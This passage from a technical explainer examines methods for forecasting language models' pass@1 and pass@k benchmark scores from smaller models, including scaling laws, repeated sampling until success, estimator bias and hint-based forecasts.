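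These exclusions remove the problems that small models appear unable to solve, so the result doesn't show that performance on those problems could have been forecast. Requiring a success can also distort the results on the remaining problems, just as leaving out infinite points does when fitting logarithms. For example, if a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5% and it gets 100 attempts, its observed rate averages 1.3% in the cases with at least one success. This makes small models look better than they are, unless they get enough attempts that they rarely fail all of them.

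### Averaging before or after the logarithm

OpenAI's formula averages the logarithms of the success probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues based their compute law on it but took the logarithm of the average probability, and the two results can differ greatly. For two problems with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 5.30, which average 3.0. The average probability is 0.2525, and its negative logarithm is 1.4.

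Improvements on hard problems have more effect on the first quantity, and improvements on easy problems have more effect on the second:

| Success probabilities | Average of −log(p) | −log of average p | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.005 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 0.5 and 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 1 and 0.005 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5% |

The first and last rows have the same average logarithm but very different scores, so a correct forecast of the average logarithm doesn't determine pass@1. A single problem with p = 0 also makes the average logarithm infinite, which is why OpenAI had to exclude problems. The logarithm of the average stays finite as long as the model can solve at least one problem.

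### Sampling until the model succeeds

An evaluator can keep sampling hard problems instead of excluding them. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each problem until the model had succeeded r times, with r set to 1 or 2. If this took K attempts, they estimated p as r/K. They gave up after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval problems and 100,000 on the others.

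They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text. Each model saw 20 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the largest model's pass@1 from the six smaller ones, with a law they derived in three steps:

1. The model's loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N, so the probability of that token is exp(−cᵢ / N^α).
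2. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, which adds up the exponents.
3. The success probability is therefore exp(−c / N^α), where c is the sum of the cᵢ.

The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than all others, that every token improves at the same rate, and that a good enough model would solve the problem every time. The first assumption often fails for programming problems, since many different programs can pass the same tests.

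Hu and colleagues fitted the law first to the average success rate over the benchmark, and then to each problem separately, averaging the predictions. An average can hide slow progress on hard problems. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% between the smallest and the second-largest model. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the next three scored 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. The average success rate on these two problems rises almost entirely because of the first, which has little room left to improve.

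For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference answer. They measured how loss and success were related on easier problems, predicted the largest model's loss, and converted it to a success probability. The results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, with relative errors in brackets, were:

| Benchmark and training data | Measured pass@1 | Fit to the average | Fit to each problem |
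|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% (+9%) | 5.99% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% (+21%) | 4.40% (+3%) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% (+9%) | 0.35% (+2%) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% (−9%) | 0.31% (+19%) |

The abstract reports only the smallest error among the four per-problem forecasts, 0.05%. That is 0.003 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 0.01 points that would remain even with 10,000 samples for every HumanEval problem, so such a close match was partly luck. The target model also had only about 2.5 times the training compute of the largest model in the fit, whereas GPT-4 had at least 1,000 times the compute of the largest model used to forecast its score.

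Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the value of p that makes the data most probable, but their stopping rule still biases it upwards (see the section on estimation). Stopping at the first success overestimates a small p by a factor of about log(1/p), which is 9 for p = 0.0001. This factor grows as p shrinks, so it overestimates the weakest models most. Stopping at the second success overestimates a small p by a factor of about 2. With two or more successes, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased. The bias may not affect all the results, because the success rates reported for the two HumanEval problems are multiples of 1/1,600 and cannot have come from stopping after one or two successes.

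Even this much sampling did not make every task predictable. Eight further tasks asked models to copy unusual patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. In three of them, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts per question. In the other five, log(−log p) fell faster and faster as models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the large ones. Hu and colleagues fitted these curves after the fact rather than forecasting them.

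They also removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "It", which small models produced by chance about as often as large ones did. At success rates near 0.001%, a few such questions can make up most of a weak model's score and obscure the trend.

### One law for compute and attempts

The forecasts so far predict the score with one attempt. Krajewski and colleagues combined compute and attempts in a single law for coding benchmarks. With Q for pass@k,

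log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C · log k

At one attempt, log k is zero and the law reduces to −log Q = A · C^α. Here α is negative, because this formula multiplies by C^α where earlier versions divided by it. For a fixed model, −log Q is a power law in k with exponent β + δ log C. If δ is negative, attempts help more when training compute is larger. The same term changes the compute exponent to α + δ log k, so compute also helps more when k is larger. The single constant δ therefore describes both the steeper attempts curves of large models and the steeper compute laws that Schaeffer and colleagues found by fitting each k separately.

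The two Pythia curves for MATH from the earlier section on rising scores can illustrate this. Pythia-70M had a = 8.03 and b = 0.19, and Pythia-12B had a = 4.11 and b = 0.37. If c is training compute as a multiple of Pythia-12B's, the joint law through these two models is

log(−log Q) = log 4.11 − 0.13 log c − 0.37 log k − 0.035 log c · log k

For a model with ten times the compute of Pythia-12B, it gives:

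| | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |
| Ten times the compute, no interaction | 4.8% | 57% | 90% |
| Ten times the compute, with interaction | 4.8% | 68% | 95% |

The interaction has no effect at one attempt but adds 11 percentage points at 100 attempts. It also changes how many attempts a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Pythia-12B needs a little over two attempts to match one attempt by the larger model, but about 600 to match 100.

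The value of β depends on the unit of compute. In the formula above, β is the slope for Pythia-12B, −0.37. With compute measured in FLOPs, β is instead the slope for a model trained with a single FLOP, which the same law puts at +1.4. The combined slope β + δ log C is therefore more informative than β alone. The law also fails for very weak models. With these constants, the slope reaches zero at about 1/40,000 of Pythia-12B's compute, and below that the law predicts that scores fall as attempts increase, which is impossible.

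Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to HumanEval results from models trained with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and k up to 32. The average error was 1.1 percentage points (6.3% of the score) on the data used for the fit and 2.8 points (7.9%) on the held-out results. The held-out results include both larger models, with up to about six times as much compute, and larger values of k, so we can't tell from the average which was harder to predict.

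For LBPP, another set of Python problems, they plotted the joint law's predicted curves but gave held-out errors only for the simpler law at one attempt. That error was 1.5 points, a relative error of 13% because LBPP scores are low. The evidence that the joint law can forecast larger models' scores therefore comes from one benchmark.

### Why attempts help larger models more

Part of the interaction follows from arithmetic. When success is rare on every problem, pass@k is close to k times pass@1, so

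−log(pass@k) ≈ −log(pass@1) − log k

Doubling the number of attempts then subtracts 0.69 from any model's negative log pass rate. This is a 9% reduction for a weak model whose negative log pass rate is 8, but a 17% reduction for a stronger model at 4. The stronger model's curve is therefore about twice as steep on logarithmic axes, even if training only raised every success probability by the same factor.

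Krajewski and colleagues motivate their formula with a similar approximation, but their derivation has +log k where it should have −log k, and it gives every problem the same success probability. They describe the law as empirical and leave open how it relates to problem difficulty.

The approximation no longer holds once the model solves many problems within k attempts. The slope then depends on how many very hard problems remain, and *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* offers a reason why training could leave fewer of them. It analyses a linear model that predicts a number from fixed features. In this setup, the correct answer to each problem varies randomly around a mean, with more variation on some problems than others, and an attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the answer is close enough to the prediction. On a real benchmark, the model's answers vary rather than the correct one, but the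 paper argues that this difference does not affect the exponents.

A problem can be hard in this model because its answers are so spread out that few land near any prediction. It can also be hard because the prediction is far from the mean, which more training data can correct. The failure rate after k attempts has one term for each cause:

1 − pass@k ≈ P · k^(−b) + R · k^(−g)

The exponent b depends only on the task, while g is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. For large k, the term with the smaller exponent dominates. Suppose b is 0.5 and g starts at 0.2. Halving the squared error raises g to 0.4, which steepens the curve. Halving it again raises g to 0.8, but the observed slope stops at 0.5 because the remaining failures come from problems that training cannot make easier.

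The joint law's slope has no such limit and keeps growing with log C, so if the solvable model is right, the joint law will eventually overestimate the performance of very large models at large k. The solvable model also implies that a budget should go to training while the slope is still rising, and to more attempts once it has levelled off.

Levi tested the prediction on a small language model, Flan-T5-small, fine-tuned on between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K solutions written by a larger model. The slope of its failure curve rose with the number of solutions and then levelled off. This supports the mechanism when a small model is fine-tuned. Levi conjectures that it extends to pretraining large language models, but the slope might have a different limit in a larger or different model.

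### Treating attempts as a form of help

The same grid of models and attempts can also serve to forecast pass@1. Van Adrichem and colleagues call anything that makes a benchmark easier by an adjustable amount a hint, and they include extra attempts among their examples. The hint level is H = log₂(k), so one attempt is level 0, two attempts are level 1, and each further level doubles k. They fit all models and levels together with one S-shaped curve:

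score = max(F, L + (U − L) · σ(β₁ · log₁₀ C + β₂ · H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

L and U are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and F is a floor for models that have not yet begun to improve. To forecast a larger model's score with one attempt per problem, one enters the model's compute and sets H to 0.

This formula has no interaction term, so doubling k has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, at every model size. The formula can still agree with the joint law when success is rare, because multiplying every weak model's score by k is a constant shift on the formula's scale but produces different slopes on the log(−log Q) scale. Whether compute and attempts interact therefore depends partly on how one transforms the score.

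The joint curve fit the pass@k data well, and its forecasts were generally better than those of an S-shaped curve fitted only to single-attempt scores. But van Adrichem and colleagues got more accurate forecasts with another method. They showed models either the beginning of a worked solution or a random selection of its words, then averaged the forecasts from the two approaches. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3, though neither figure applies to pass@k.

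The baseline of 21 points was also easy to beat, because the comparison covered cases where some but not all models scored zero. For example, a curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. Forecasts from partial solutions were off by 3 points on average.

Another reason they give for avoiding repeated sampling is that a weak model may need an impractical number of attempts to succeed even once. But partial solutions have to be written first. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the team had frontier models solve the problems and then remove the final answers. Pass@k needs only a verifier, so it remains an option for problems that have tests but no known solution.

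| Forecast | What it needs | Compute of target relative to largest fitted model | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least one success by every model on every included problem | at least 1,000 times | Very accurate on the group shown |
| Hu and colleagues | Up to 100,000 samples per problem, and reference answers for the hardest | 2.5 times | 0.05% to 19% of the score |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores at many values of k and compute | up to about 6 times | 7.9% of the score |
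| Van Adrichem and colleagues, using pass@k | Scores at several k for each small model | varied | Generally below the baseline's |

The errors are not directly comparable, because the targets differ in k, benchmark and distance from the fitted models.

### When a larger k helps to predict a single attempt

Computing pass@k at more values of k adds no data unless the evaluator also draws more samples. Suppose an evaluator draws 64 samples per problem and no problem has more than one success. The Codex estimator then gives k/64 for each problem with a success and zero for the rest, so the estimated pass@k is exactly k times the estimated pass@1. The scores at larger k are much higher, but they add no information beyond pass@1.

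Van Adrichem and colleagues prove more generally that if the same rule determines every model's score at each hint level from its score without hints, the extra levels cannot improve the best possible forecast. Their example is a hint that replaces the model's answer with the correct one 30% of the time. It raises every score to at least 30%, but two models that scored zero without it still have identical scores. Extra attempts would also add no information if all problems were equally hard for any given model, because pass@k would then be 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k.

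Pass@k at a larger k adds information when models with the same pass@1 differ in how their successes are spread across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.01, while another always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 1%, but their pass@100 scores are 63% and 1%. If more compute reduces −log(p) by 40% on every problem a model can solve, the first model's pass@1 rises to 6.3% and the second's stays at 1%. The gap in pass@100 would have helped predict this, but detecting it requires enough samples for some problems to have several successes.

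In other cases, forecasting pass@k at a larger k answers a different question from forecasting pass@1. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on each of two benchmarks, using thousands of samples per problem on AIME and about a thousand on Humanity's Last Exam. On AIME, pass@k put the models in the same order as pass@1 for every k up to 50. On Humanity's Last Exam, Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50. Even a perfect forecast of pass@50 would therefore have given almost no indication of which of these models was best with one attempt.
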